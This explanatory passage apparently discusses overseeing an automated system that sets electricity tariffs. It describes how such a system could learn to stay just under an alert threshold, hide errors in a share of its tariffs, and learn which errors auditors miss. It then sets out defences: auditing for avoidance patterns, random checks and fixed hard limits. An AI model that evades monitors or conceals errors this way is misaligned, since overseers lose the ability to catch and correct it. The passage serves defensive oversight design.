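Developers can reduce this risk by keeping pauses out of the training data. If 19 pauses in 20 are false alarms, a system that learns from all of them will mostly learn to avoid harmless tariffs that look unusual. The system should learn only from errors the auditors have confirmed.

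Auditors can also look for signs of avoidance. If the alert goes off when a tariff is 50 per cent above or below the table, and the system sets hundreds of tariffs 48 or 49 per cent away from it but almost none 51 per cent away, it has probably learned where the limit is. Random checks help too, because the system can't predict them. Suppose it hides errors in 2 per cent of its tariffs and auditors check ten a day. Their chance of examining a bad one is 18 per cent on the first day, but more than 99 per cent within a month.

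Random checks find only the errors that auditors can recognise, and a capable system might learn which errors they miss. For the most dangerous errors, a fixed limit is safer because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing. The meters could reject any tariff below 15p between 5 and 8 p.m., whatever the system has learned.
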